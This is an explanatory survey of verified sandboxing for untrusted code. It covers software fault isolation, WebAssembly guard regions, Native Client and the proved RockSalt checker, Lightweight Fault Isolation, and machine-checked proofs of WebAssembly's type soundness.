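# Verified WebAssembly and software-fault-isolation runtimes for executing untrusted code

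## What is a software sandbox, and what would a proof about one have to show?

A software sandbox lets one program, the host, run untrusted code inside its own process while limiting which memory that code can access and which instructions it can reach. Operating systems isolate processes by giving each its own address space, and the processor blocks any access outside it. Code within a single process has no such isolation, so a plugin with a stray pointer can overwrite the data of the application that loaded it. Software fault isolation (SFI) addresses this by adding checks to the untrusted code's memory accesses and jumps. WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable low-level bytecode that browsers and servers compile to machine code, gets a similar result from the design of the language and checks that its compiler inserts. Both approaches enforce isolation in software, and a single missing check can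 let untrusted code escape, so several research groups have tried to prove that no check is missing.

### Why hosts run untrusted code in their own process

The obvious alternative is to put untrusted code in a separate process, but its main drawback is that calls between processes are slow. Each call has to enter the operating system kernel, copy its arguments, save the registers and switch address spaces, then repeat the process on return. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced SFI in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). On a workstation of the time, they measured about 205 microseconds for a one-byte round trip between processes, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary procedure call and about 1.1 for a call into their sandbox.

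The inserted checks made untrusted code slower. Across Wahbe and colleagues' benchmark programs, they added about 4% to running time when they covered writes and jumps, and about 22% on the same workstation when they covered reads as well. This slowdown is worth accepting where host and sandbox exchange many short calls. In one test, a Postgres query called user-written geometry functions 1.4 million times. SFI added 5.7% to the query's running time, and Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 32%.

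Hardware has changed a great deal since then, but the argument still applies. Fastly and Cloudflare, which run customers' programs on "edge" servers close to the people using them, place many customers' Wasm code in one process. Mozilla compiles some third-party C libraries in Firefox to Wasm, so that a bug in a library stays inside that library. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021; the title is Russian for "trust, but verify") describes both uses and the possible consequences of a sandbox escape, in which sandboxed code reads, writes or jumps outside what the host allotted to it. On an edge server, an escape could let one customer steal another's data or the provider's encryption keys. In Firefox, it could turn a flaw in a minor library into control of the renderer, the part of the browser that processes web pages.

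### Masking addresses and confining jumps

The original SFI technique relies on giving each sandbox a block of addresses that all share the same upper bits. Take a sandbox of 64 KiB that starts at address 0x50000. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) Since 64 KiB is 2^16 bytes, the last four digits select a byte within the sandbox, and the leading 5 identifies the sandbox. Before each write, the compiler inserts two instructions that clear the upper bits of the target address and then set them to the right value. A write aimed at 0x91234, well outside the sandbox, comes out like this:

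```
0x91234 AND 0x0FFFF = 0x01234
0x01234 OR  0x50000 = 0x51234
```

The mask leaves an address unchanged if it is already inside the sandbox, so it has no effect on a program that stays within bounds. If a program tries to write outside the sandbox, the mask redirects the write back inside without detecting the error. The redirected write can't harm the host, but it may harm the program itself. Wahbe and colleagues also described a version that compares the address's upper bits with the sandbox's and stops the program if they don't match. This helps with debugging but takes four instructions instead of two.

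Masking an address works only if the mask runs before the write. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) gives an example with three consecutive instructions that compute an address, mask it, and write to it. If a jump from elsewhere in the program lands directly on the write, the mask never runs and the address can be anything. Keeping jumps inside the sandbox's own code does not prevent this, because the write is part of that code.

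Wahbe and colleagues solved this by reserving certain registers for the inserted code. Every write whose target address can't be determined in advance goes through a reserved register, which only the inserted code may modify. That register already holds an address inside the sandbox whenever a jump can happen, so a jump that skips the mask causes a write to the wrong address, but one still inside the sandbox. The other solution is to forbid jumps that land between a mask and the instruction it protects. Google's Native Client, a sandbox for machine code in the Chrome browser, did roughly this.

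Tan reduces the goal to a two-part policy. Every read and write must fall within the sandbox's data region, and every jump must go either to its code region or to one of a fixed set of outside entry points, through which the sandboxed code asks the host for services. The two regions and the entry points must not overlap. Because writes never reach the code region and jumps never reach the data region, the program cannot rewrite its own instructions or run its data as code. Many practical systems skip the checks on reads to save time. A proof about such a system would show that the sandboxed code cannot corrupt the host's data, but not that it cannot read it.

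### How WebAssembly builds confinement into the language

Wasm moves much of this work from machine code into the rules of a language. A Wasm program comes as a module, which *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) describes as a collection of code, data and explicit connections to the outside. Its functions have declared types, and its main storage is linear memory, a contiguous block of bytes that the program accesses by index, starting from zero. When a C program is compiled to Wasm, its pointers become indices into this block, so the program cannot express a host address.

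Wasm also restricts control flow. It has blocks, loops and conditionals, and a branch can only go to a block or loop that encloses it. To call a function chosen at run time, a program supplies an index into a table, and the compiled code checks that the entry exists and has the expected type. Return addresses sit on a stack that the program cannot access. Wasm has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, so it has no counterpart to the jump that skips a mask.

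A module also has no direct access to files or the network. It can reach them only through functions that the host provides as imports, which often come from a standard set called the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI).

These rules protect the host, but they don't protect the module from its own mistakes. *Walma* (2026) explains that a module's stack, heap and global data share one linear memory with no enforced boundaries between them, so an overflowing buffer can corrupt adjacent data. The sandbox still protects the host when this happens, so a proof of sandboxing doesn't show that the code inside works properly.

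### The arithmetic of guard regions

A compiler has to translate each linear-memory index into a machine address and stop indices that run past the end of the memory. The simple way to stop them is to compare every index with the memory's current size, but the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used Wasm runtime, put the resulting slowdown at between 1.2 and 1.8 times. On 64-bit machines, most runtimes avoid the comparison by using a guard region, a stretch of unmapped addresses next to the sandbox's memory where any access causes a hardware fault.

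Each access uses a machine address of the form B + a + o, where B is the start of the linear memory, a is the index that the program computed, and o is a constant offset written into the instruction. In the original form of Wasm, a and o are both 32-bit unsigned numbers, so each is at most 2^32 − 1 and their sum is at most 2^33 − 2, just under 8 GiB (2^33 bytes). If the runtime reserves 4 GiB for the memory and another 4 GiB as a guard, every access the program can make begins within those 8 GiB. The access either reaches the sandbox's own memory or faults, and if it faults, the runtime stops the program. A module with only 64 KiB of memory gets the same reservation, with everything beyond its 64 KiB inaccessible.

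A single access can cover 16 bytes, so one that starts at the last possible address runs 14 bytes past the 8 GiB. The source code of Firefox's Wasm engine (Mozilla, 2021) allows extra guard space for such overruns. A write that straddles the boundary is harmless only if the processor faults before any of the write takes effect. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, knew of no firm guarantee about that order on ARM processors, so they proved their SFI system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), safe even if the fault always comes last.

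The more important assumption is that a and o are below 2^32. Registers on these machines hold 64 bits, so the upper 32 must be zero when the address is calculated. If a compiler bug causes the processor to treat the index as signed, an index with its top bit set becomes negative, and the access lands up to 2 GiB (2^31 bytes) before the base. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that the runtime by default puts a 2 GiB guard region in front of each memory to catch this mistake, although a correct compiler would never need it.

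Guard regions simplify a proof by reducing a question about memory to one about numbers. If the runtime has set up the reservation properly, it is enough to show that B is the true base and that the other two values are below 2^32. The reservations use up address space, however, and a 48-bit address space, the usual size today, has room for at most 32,768 of them at 8 GiB each. Firefox uses a guard of about 32 MiB and inserts explicit checks for the rare instruction with a larger offset, according to *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), by the team that develops SpiderMonkey, the browser's engine.

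The trick doesn't work for 64-bit memories, which became part of the standard with Wasm 3.0 (Rossberg 2025). An index into one can be as large as any address on the machine, so no reservation is big enough. The runtime has to check bounds explicitly again, and the SpiderMonkey team reports slowdowns from 10% to over 100%. A proof that depends on the 8 GiB arithmetic does not apply to these memories.

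### The layers underneath

Several layers have to work for a Wasm program to be confined. The language's rules must leave a valid program no way to refer to anything outside what it has been allotted. The compiler must then preserve that property in the code it emits, which is hard because Wasm compilers usually insert the safety checks first and optimise afterwards. Johnson and colleagues cite a bug in Lucet, the compiler that Fastly used at the time, in a step that moves repeated computations out of loops. The bug let a carefully built Wasm program escape the sandbox.

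Below the compiler, the machine code must do what its designers think it does. Early versions of LFI had holes because its developers had overlooked ways that some permitted instructions could change registers. The runtime, the part of the host that sets up sandboxes and serves their requests, must reserve the right memory and pass the right base address. It must also refuse requests to do anything the program may not do itself. The operating system must keep the guard regions unmapped and report any faults caused by accessing them. The processor must execute instructions as its manual describes.

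No proof discussed so far covers all six. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything a guarantee depends on that its proof leaves out. For LFI, Sotoudeh and Yedidia proved a property of the machine code. Their TCB includes the runtime, which they assume to be correct, and a formal description of what each ARM instruction does. If that description is wrong about an instruction that matters, the sandbox can leak even if the proof contains no mistakes.

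### Sandbox safety and compiler correctness

Sandbox safety is easy to confuse with compiler correctness. Sandbox safety means that the emitted code stays confined whatever the input program, even if an attacker designed that program to break out. Compiler correctness means that the emitted code behaves as the input program does. Neither property implies the other in general. A compiler that turned every program into one that halts immediately would be safe but incorrect. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but its theorem offers no protection when the C program contains a buffer overflow.

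Wasm narrows this gap. Its specification leaves almost nothing undefined, so every valid program has a definite meaning, which includes stopping on an out-of-bounds access. Bosamiya and colleagues point out that proofs of this determinism and of compiler correctness would together establish sandbox safety. But this is an indirect way to prove safety alone.

Developers make much the same distinction in practice. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies a sandbox escape as a vulnerability, but a wrong arithmetic result that stays inside the sandbox as an ordinary bug. But a wrong value can still corrupt the program's own data and then reach the host as the result of a call. Wasmtime's developers therefore tell host developers to validate any value from sandboxed code before trusting it, even if they wrote that code themselves.

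Under the rules, it is also a vulnerability if a running program can crash the host or loop forever despite a configured limit. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude such denial of service from their threat model, along with side channels, hardware attacks, and badly designed host functions that let sandboxed code misuse the host's authority. A runtime could therefore satisfy their theorem and still have bugs that Wasmtime's developers would treat as security emergencies.

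### How a proof works, and where to put it

Testing cannot establish that a sandbox is safe, because a program can run for any number of steps on any input. The usual proof uses induction. Sotoudeh and Yedidia begin with an invariant, a condition on the registers that holds when the sandboxed code starts. They then show that if the invariant holds before a permitted instruction executes, the instruction makes no successful access outside the sandbox and either ends the program or leaves the invariant true. It follows that a run of any length makes no successful access outside the sandbox.

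For the individual steps they used an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers and bit strings true. The solver checks whether some state satisfies the invariant and yet leads to a violation. If no such state exists, the instruction is safe in every case, and nobody has to try them all. Other groups use a proof assistant, such as Coq or F*, in which people write the argument and the software checks each step. This takes much more work but can express a much wider range of theorems. F* combines the two approaches by passing many routine steps to an SMT solver.

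The most ambitious approach is to verify the whole compiler. Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work. Johnson and colleagues report that CompCert's proof took 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years. Proving only sandbox safety takes less work, and Bosamiya and colleagues proved this for their own Wasm compiler, vWasm.

A narrower proof can cover a single compiler rule. Cranelift, Wasmtime's main optimising compiler, uses many lowering rules, each of which turns an intermediate operation, such as an addition, into machine instructions. Researchers can verify these rules one at a time while the compiler remains in production use, but the compiler code around the rules stays in the TCB.

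The last option is to leave the compiler unproved and use a checker that accepts the finished machine code only if it obeys the sandbox rules. The proof must then show that the checker is sound, meaning that any code it accepts is safe under a stated model of the machine. A sound checker cannot also accept every safe program, because no algorithm can decide whether arbitrary machine code is safe. Checkers therefore accept only code that fits a limited set of recognisable patterns, and they reject some harmless programs as a result.

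A checker is attractive because it is far smaller than an optimising compiler. Once it is in place, a compiler bug that would have let a program escape the sandbox gets the program rejected instead. But each type of processor needs its own checker, and heavily optimised code is hard to analyse without rejecting legitimate programs. The designers of a proved compiler choose which instructions it emits, so they need to model only those. Bosamiya and colleagues, who built the compiler, would ideally use both a checker and a proved compiler.

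## How can a small proved checker confine native machine code?

Google built Native Client to let its Chrome browser run ordinary x86 machine code from websites safely and at the speed of native applications (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, *Native Client*, 2009). Developers used a modified compiler that inserted safety checks, but Chrome's safety did not depend on that compiler. Before running a program, Chrome passed the machine code to a checker, which had to reject anything that could break out of the sandbox. A bug in the checker could expose the browser.

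### Native Client's five rules

On 32-bit x86 processors, every memory access goes through a segment register, which selects a range of addresses, and the processor blocks accesses outside it. Native Client set these registers before the program started, so the hardware kept the program's reads and writes within its data segments and its jumps within its code segment. Reads and writes needed no masks, which kept the sandbox fast. Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist whose earlier work Google had drawn on, told The Register (2011) that the sandbox added only about 5% overhead.

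The checker still had to make sure that the program never changed or bypassed a segment register and never called the operating system directly. This is hard on x86 because instructions can be 1 to 15 bytes long, and the processor starts decoding wherever a jump lands. For example, the five hexadecimal bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 put a number into a register when decoded from the start. If a jump lands on the second byte, the processor decodes CD 80, which is a system call on Linux. A checker that decodes the program only from beginning to end would miss the system call.

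Native Client's solution was to divide the code into 32-byte blocks. A direct jump has a fixed destination, which the checker can look up. An indirect jump goes to an address that the program computes as it runs, and Native Client allowed such jumps to land only at the start of a block. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues list the resulting rules in *RockSalt* (2012), their paper on a proved checker for Native Client:

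1. Read from the first byte, the program is a sequence of legal instructions, none of which changes a segment register.
2. An instruction starts at every 32nd byte.
3. Immediately before each indirect jump comes an instruction that masks the jump's register to a multiple of 32.
4. The mask and its jump lie in the same 32-byte block.
5. Each direct jump goes to the start of an instruction, and that instruction is not an indirect jump.

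Rules 4 and 5 prevent the program from jumping over a mask. The compiler met these rules by padding the code with instructions that do nothing. Native Client also banned the ordinary return instruction, because it jumps to whatever address is on the stack. Programs had to return through a masked jump instead. The compiler therefore placed each call at the end of a block, so that the return address fell at the start of the next one.

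Google's checker was a hand-written C program of about 600 statements. In 2009 Google ran a contest to find security bugs in Native Client, and entrants found some in the checker. Morrisett and colleagues explain in the slides *Verified Software-Based Fault Isolation* that they first planned to prove Google's checker correct, but found this too hard and wrote a new one.

### RockSalt's model of the processor

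A proof about machine code needs a formal model of the processor, and none existed for the part of x86 that Native Client supports. Morrisett and colleagues wrote one in Coq. The model decodes bytes into instructions, translates each instruction into a series of simpler operations, and executes these on a mathematical version of the registers and memory. The decoder covers over 130 instructions, and the model defines the effects of more than 70 of them. Where an instruction's effect is unclear or undefined, the model allows any value, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

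To test the model, the group compiled random C programs and ran them on both the model and a real processor, comparing the registers after each instruction. They compared over 10 million executed instructions in about 60 hours on an eight-core machine. But compilers rarely emit some instruction forms, and these tests missed an error in one of them. The group found the error only when they tried to prove that no sequence of bytes decodes to two different instructions. The proof failed because they had flipped one bit in a rare encoding of MOV, the instruction that copies data. They also tested the model on random byte sequences, which include the unusual forms.

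### From patterns to a checker

RockSalt recognises legal code with three patterns. NoControlFlow matches allowed instructions that do not jump, and DirectJump matches jumps and calls to fixed destinations. MaskedJump matches a mask followed immediately by an indirect jump or call through the same register. A program written in Coq turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input byte.

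The program builds each table by working out what remains of a pattern after each possible byte. For example, the first byte of MaskedJump must be 83, and the second identifies the register: E0 for EAX, E1 for ECX, and so on. After 83 E0, the rest of the match must be E0 FF and then either E0, for a jump through EAX, or D0, for a call through EAX. Each distinct remainder becomes a state, so the state records which register the mask used. A pattern has finitely many remainders, and the largest of the three automata has only 61 states.

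That leaves a short main loop. It starts at the first byte, marks its current position as a valid destination, and tries the three patterns there. If one matches, the loop moves past the matched bytes and repeats. If none does, the checker rejects the program. The loop also records the destination of each direct jump. At the end, the checker checks that it has marked every recorded destination and every 32nd byte.

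Here is a ten-byte program that tries to cheat:

```
offset 0   B8 08 00 00 00   put 8 in EAX
offset 5   83 E0 E0         clear the lowest five bits of EAX
offset 8   FF E0            jump to the address in EAX
```

At offset 0, MaskedJump fails because the first byte is not 83, but NoControlFlow matches five bytes. The loop marks offset 0 and moves to offset 5, where MaskedJump matches the remaining bytes. The loop marks offset 5 and finishes without marking offset 8. The only multiple of 32 in the program is 0, which is marked, so the checker accepts the program.

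The program is written to reach the jump at offset 8 without going through the mask. It fails because the mask changes the 8 to 0, so the program goes back to its beginning and loops forever. A direct jump to offset 8 would skip the mask, but the checker would reject it because offset 8 has no mark. The checker would also reject the program if the mask started at offset 29 and the jump at offset 32, because the checker's loop matches the two instructions as a unit and would leave offset 32 unmarked.

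### Why a masked jump takes two steps

The proof uses the same inductive pattern as Sotoudeh and Yedidia's later proof for LFI. Morrisett and colleagues call a machine state *appropriate* if the code and data segments do not overlap, the segment registers still point to them, the next instruction lies in the code segment, and the program's code has not changed. A state is *locally safe* if it is appropriate and the next instruction starts at a position that the loop marked. If every instruction led from one locally safe state to another, the induction would be straightforward.

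A masked jump breaks this pattern. Once the mask in the example has run, the next instruction is at offset 8, which has no mark. The state is still appropriate, but it is no longer locally safe. The proof therefore needs a weaker condition that allows a short detour:

> For k > 0, an appropriate state is *k-safe* if every state that can follow it in one step is either locally safe or (k − 1)-safe.

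No state is 0-safe, so a 1-safe state must lead directly to a locally safe one. The main theorem is that every locally safe state is k-safe for some k, which is 1 for ordinary instructions and direct jumps and 2 for a masked jump. In the example, the state at offset 5 leads to the state at offset 8 with EAX holding a multiple of 32. The checker has already confirmed that every multiple of 32 in the program has a mark, so the jump must land in a locally safe state. This makes the state at offset 8 1-safe and the state at offset 5 2-safe.

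For an instruction that does not jump, the proof only needs to show that it leaves the segment registers unchanged, writes only to the data segments, and moves execution forward by exactly its own length. The group also had to prove that the automata and the processor model decode the same bytes into the same instructions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

RockSalt's checker takes about 80 lines of Coq. On a C program of about 200,000 lines, it ran in 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's checker. On small programs, the two had no measurable difference in speed. RockSalt's checker is smaller partly because it handles only 32-bit code without floating-point instructions, so the group had to compile their test programs with a setting that avoids those instructions. The processor model also leaves out interrupts, page tables and concurrency.

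The checker that would run in the browser differs slightly from the one Morrisett and colleagues proved. Coq can export the checker as OCaml code, but that would have added OCaml's compiler and runtime system to the TCB. They instead translated the main loop by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C. The automata, which contain most of the detail, come straight from the proved generator. To look for translation mistakes, they compared the C version with Google's checker on over 2,000 randomly generated programs, and the two always agreed. Both also rejected a set of hand-written unsafe programs. These results are reassuring about ordinary code but are weaker evidence about hostile code, because the random programs all came from a compiler designed to follow the rules.

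The theorem also assumes that the host loads the program and sets up its segments correctly. It does not cover Native Client's runtime, which had its own overflow bug.

### When the processor model is wrong

The proof also depends on RockSalt's processor model, which contained errors. *SaltShaker*, a tool from the University of Washington's PLSE research group, compared the model with descriptions of x86 instructions from STOKE, a separate project. For each instruction, a solver checked whether the two agreed on every possible machine state. In under two hours, SaltShaker covered more than 15,000 instruction variants and found seven bugs in RockSalt's model and one in STOKE. The developers of both projects fixed them.

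A proof over a wrong model can still be valuable, depending on what the model gets wrong. If the model adds two numbers incorrectly, the three facts about ordinary instructions remain true and the sandbox still holds. But if it gives an instruction the wrong length, the checker and the processor start reading the next instruction at different bytes, and an attacker could hide a system call there. A single decoding error could therefore be enough for an escape. Morrisett and a colleague had earlier formalised just seven x86 instructions for a similar sandbox, and other researchers still found several bugs in that system's decoder.

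Models of x86 have since become much more complete. In *sail-x86*, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) model 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual. They used a language model to translate the manual into formal definitions, reviewed the result, and compared it with Intel and AMD processors. They then booted whole operating systems on it, which exposed errors that the tests of single instructions had missed, including some in segmentation, the mechanism Native Client relied on to confine reads and writes.

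Ueyama and Shinagawa also found a bug in the manual itself, so even a perfect transcription would have produced a wrong model. Comparing a model with real hardware, or with another model that other people built, can catch such mistakes.

### Proving every program, or proving the checker once

ARMor, a 2011 system for ARM processors, proves the safety of each program separately. It rewrites the program to put a check before every potentially dangerous operation, and then a proof assistant produces a new proof that the result is safe. Neither the rewriter nor a separate checker has to be trusted, because a mistake in the rewriting would make the proof fail. According to Morrisett and colleagues, ARMor took about 2.5 hours on a program of 300 instructions, or 30 seconds per instruction. RockSalt, whose proof covers every program it accepts, checks about a million instructions per second. ARMor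 is too slow for a browser loading web pages, but the delay might be acceptable for a small embedded controller whose software rarely changes.

A general proof can also remain valid when the rules change. In *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead*, Emamdoost and McCamant (2018) wanted to remove some of the padding that Native Client's blocks require. They allowed an instruction to cross from one block into the next if the bytes after the boundary are also safe to execute as a separate instruction stream. Their checker starts a new pass at each block and ends the pass when it reaches code it has already checked. It therefore examines each byte as a possible starting point at most once, so checking time still grows linearly with program size.

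To prove the new checker, Emamdoost and McCamant changed about 20 lines of RockSalt's Coq model and added about 650 lines of proof, reusing most of the original proofs, which ran to about 10,000 lines. The relaxed rule cut running time by an average of 8.6% on a set of 32-bit benchmarks. Their Coq version does not include ending each pass early, a shortcut they justified with an informal argument.

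By then Native Client was in decline. In May 2017 Google announced that it would phase out most support for it in Chrome in favour of Wasm, which also worked in other browsers. Emamdoost and McCamant call this choice understandable because Chrome's TCB already included a JavaScript compiler, which reduced the advantage of a small checker. Native Client did adopt RockSalt's table-based method before it was retired.

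### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Interest in checking native code revived with the spread of 64-bit ARM processors (ARM64). All their instructions are four bytes long and start at multiples of four, so a jump cannot land in the middle of one. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, used this property to build LFI, which can fit about 65,000 sandboxes of 4 GiB each in one address space.

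LFI returns to Wahbe and colleagues' idea of reserved registers. Each sandbox starts at a multiple of 4 GiB, so the lower 32 bits of its base address are zero. Register x21 holds the base, and the program may never change it. Register x18 is reserved for addresses that have been made safe. To read from the address in register x1, the program runs:

```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw    x18 = base + lower 32 bits of x1
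ldr x0, [x18]             read from the address in x18
```

If the base is 0x700000000 and x1 holds 0x912345678, then x18 becomes 0x712345678, which is inside the sandbox. As in Wahbe and colleagues' scheme, a jump straight to the second instruction is harmless. Simple reads and writes don't need the extra instruction, because ARM64 has a form of memory access that performs the same addition without added overhead.

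The checker makes a single pass over the code and enforces three conditions:

- Reads, writes and indirect jumps must use a reserved register or a form of address that is always safe.
- Only approved instructions may change a reserved register.
- Every instruction must be on a list of permitted ones.

In 2024, the core of the checker was 300 lines of Rust, not counting the disassembler and other components it relied on. By October 2025, *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) described a checker of about 400 lines that processes more than 500 MiB of code per second.

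Yedidia measured an average slowdown of 6.4% on an Apple M1 laptop and 7.3% on a Google cloud server. Without checks on reads, the slowdown fell to about 1%. On the seven benchmarks that also ran under Wasm, Wasmtime was 47% slower than native code on the server and 67% slower on the laptop. The fastest Wasm system, which Yedidia had modified, was about 16% slower on both machines. These figures are for 2023-era software, and Wasm does more work, such as checking the type of each function called through a table.

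### The proof of LFI's checker

Sotoudeh and Yedidia formally verified LFI's ARM64 checker in 2025, using the invariant and solver described in the previous section. The proof is practical because the checker is stateless, meaning that it checks each instruction on its own. The 2024 version was not stateless, because it let a program move the stack pointer without a check if a later instruction in the same stretch of code was certain to use that pointer. The developers dropped this optimisation, which slowed programs only slightly.

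An ARM64 instruction has 32 bits, so there are only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them to find the ones it accepts. They then ran the solver on each accepted instruction, which took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. The solver found no bugs in the checker, but the work uncovered errors and omissions in LFI's written specification.

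In RockSalt's terms, every permitted instruction has k = 1, which requires a looser invariant. An instruction may read from the stack and then move the stack pointer by a few bytes, which can leave it just outside the sandbox. The invariant therefore allows the stack pointer to be up to 128 MiB beyond either end of the sandbox in the more spacious layout, where 4 GiB of unmapped addresses surround each sandbox. If the program uses the pointer while it is outside, the access faults.

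This method also avoids RockSalt's translation problem, because Sotoudeh and Yedidia tested the actual checker on every possible input instead of proving a Coq version and rewriting it in C. But their TCB contains more unproved software, including the solver, a tool that interprets Arm's formal description of its processors, and their own Python code connecting the two. They also had to disable parts of Arm's description for atomic operations, which threads use to coordinate access to shared memory, so the proof does not cover race conditions.

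### Adoption since the proof

In October 2025, Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, some of them at Google, published *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, which proposed adding LFI to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software. Their main example is Android, which runs media decoders and encoders in a separate process for safety. They estimate that communication between processes adds roughly 50% overhead to audio encoding. With LFI, decoding audio on a Pixel 9 phone took about 11% longer than with no sandbox. They planned to use LFI for Android's media libraries first and hoped to offer it to app developers later.

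LLVM's documentation for version 22.1, released in 2026, lists LFI as a supported target for ARM64, but the design has changed since the proof. The base address is now in x27 and safe addresses are in x28. Another reserved register, x25, points to a small area where the runtime keeps information about each thread, and the sandboxed program can read and write there. The 2025 invariant has no such register, so the proof does not automatically cover the version in LLVM. Extending it would require a new invariant and another run of the solver, which should be much easier than revising a handwritten proof.

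Sotoudeh and Yedidia's proof does not cover the x86-64 version of LFI, which must handle variable-length instructions and uses 32-byte blocks much as Native Client did. The x86-64 checker must recognise sequences of several instructions, and there are far too many combinations to test one by one. Sotoudeh and Yedidia suggest having the solver handle families of instructions at once, with details such as constants left as unknowns.

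## Is the WebAssembly language itself proved safe?

Wasm's designers chose their own instructions, whereas a checker for native code has to work with instructions that processor designers chose for other purposes. Since its first version, the official Wasm standard has included a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of how programs run. Researchers can therefore prove properties of all Wasm programs at once, without reference to any particular engine. The central result, type soundness, is that a program that passes Wasm's checks before it runs never reaches a state for which the semantics has no rule.

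### How the rules run a program

The semantics describes execution as a series of small steps between configurations. A configuration consists of a store, a frame and the list of instructions still to run. The store holds every memory, table, function and global variable that exists. The frame holds the current function's local variables and a list of the store items its module may use. *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* (Rao, 2025) explains these parts in detail.

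Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack and leave their results on it. The semantics writes the values on the stack at the front of the instruction list, so a step looks like this:

```
i32.const 2   i32.const 1   i32.add   →   i32.const 3
```

The rule for `i32.add` applies only if two 32-bit integers (i32) come just before it. If the program were only `i32.const 1` followed by `i32.add`, no rule would apply and the program would be *stuck*. The standard would then put no limit on what an engine running it could do.

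Every module must pass validation before it runs, and validation excludes such programs by giving each instruction a type. The type of `i32.const` is [] → [i32], because it takes nothing from the stack and pushes an integer onto it. The type of `i32.add` is [i32 i32] → [i32]. After the two constants in the example, the stack has type [i32 i32], which matches the input type of `i32.add`. With only one constant, the addition would be missing an input, and the engine would reject the module.

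Two theorems connect these types to the steps. In the form that Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, proved, they amount to this:

*Preservation* means that if a configuration has a type and takes a step, the new configuration has the same type. *Progress* means that a configuration with a type has finished with a list of values, has stopped with a trap, or can take another step.

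Together they give a proof by induction, like those for RockSalt and LFI, that a valid program never gets stuck, however long it runs. The invariant here is that the program has a type.

### Where memory safety comes from

A trap is Wasm's way of stopping a program that attempts something forbidden. Suppose that a module has one 64 KiB page of memory and runs two instructions:

```
i32.const 65534
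i32.load
```

The load would read four bytes starting at index 65,534, but the last byte of the memory is at 65,535. Validation accepts the program because it checks only that the index is a 32-bit integer, not what its value is. Under the semantics, the load produces the value of the four bytes if they all lie inside the memory, and traps otherwise. This program therefore traps, which type soundness allows as a way for a program to end.

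Type soundness doesn't show that the rule for loads is safe, however. If a faulty semantics let an out-of-range load return four bytes from another module's memory, the result would still be a 32-bit integer, so preservation and progress would still hold. Memory safety also depends on the content of the rules, which let a program reach only the items that its frame lists. Type soundness adds that a valid program never reaches a state the rules don't cover.

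The theorems also depend on the host obeying constraints that the language cannot enforce. Host functions can do things that no Wasm instruction can, so *Soundness*, an appendix to the WebAssembly standard, lists the constraints they must obey. For example, a host function must never shrink a memory or change the value of a constant global variable.

### Machine-checked proofs and the errors they exposed

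Wasm's designers stated that their type system was sound, both in a 2017 paper and in the draft standard, but nobody had published a proof until Watt wrote one in the proof assistant Isabelle. It ran to about 11,000 lines, of which about 700 defined the language. The attempt exposed several errors in the draft, and some of them made the type system unsound:

- A trap should pass outwards through every enclosing block and function call until it ends the program. The draft's rules could leave it stuck partway.
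- The typing rule for `return` accepted a return outside any function, where it had no meaning.
- The constraints on host functions were too weak. A host function could obey all of them and still make a valid program crash.

The working group corrected all three. The fix for `return` was not obvious, and Watt helped by modelling several candidates before the group chose one.

Watt's proof covered a pre-1.0 draft of Wasm. It also left out two stages before execution: decoding a module's binary file, and instantiation, in which the host allocates the module's memory and connects its imports. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (Watt, Rao and colleagues, 2021) filled much of this gap with two versions, together called WasmCert. The Isabelle version moved to the 1.0 standard and added a verified treatment of instantiation. A new Coq version added definitions of binary decoding and Wasm's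 arithmetic.

Rao later extended the Coq version to Wasm 2.0 and found several more mistakes in the standard, some of which its editor has fixed. Rao also turned the Coq definitions into an interpreter and ran the official test suite on it. The tests revealed mistakes in the Coq version, which Rao corrected until every test passed. As with RockSalt's processor model, a proof can succeed even if a definition it relies on is slightly wrong.

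The seminar report *Utilising and Scaling the WebAssembly Semantics* (Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues) says that by June 2025 the Coq version covered Wasm 2.0 and tail calls, a feature of Wasm 3.0. The project's own description, WasmCert-Coq, lists SIMD instructions, which process several values at once, and some new arithmetic as exceptions. The Isabelle version reached 2.0 later that year. *Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0* (Kalkauskas, 2025) reports that the update changed most of the existing work, including the soundness proof and the verified type checker.

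### A proved interpreter for testing compilers

A formal semantics can also provide the correct results to test real engines against. Wasmtime's developers use fuzzing, in which a program generates many random test cases. Each test needs an oracle, which Wasmtime's *Fuzzing* defines as the code that determines whether a test has revealed a bug. In differential fuzzing, the oracle runs the same Wasm module on two engines and compares the results.

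The standard's official reference interpreter was the natural engine to compare with, but it was too slow, and Wasmtime's developers had given up on it. Its maintainers chose not to speed it up because they wanted its code to stay close to the text of the standard. WasmRef-Isabelle, which Watt, Trela and colleagues presented at the programming-language conference PLDI in 2023, avoids this trade-off. This interpreter updates its data in place, as ordinary fast software does, and comes with an Isabelle proof that its results agree with WasmCert's semantics, so people don't have to compare its code with the standard by eye.

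The speed figures come from slides by Trela, who did the soundness proof in a few months as a fourth-year student project:

| Oracle | Tests run | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference interpreter | 1,900,091 | 48 seconds |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | 2,740,908 | under 1 second |
| Wasmi, an unproved interpreter written in Rust | 2,793,736 | under 1 second |

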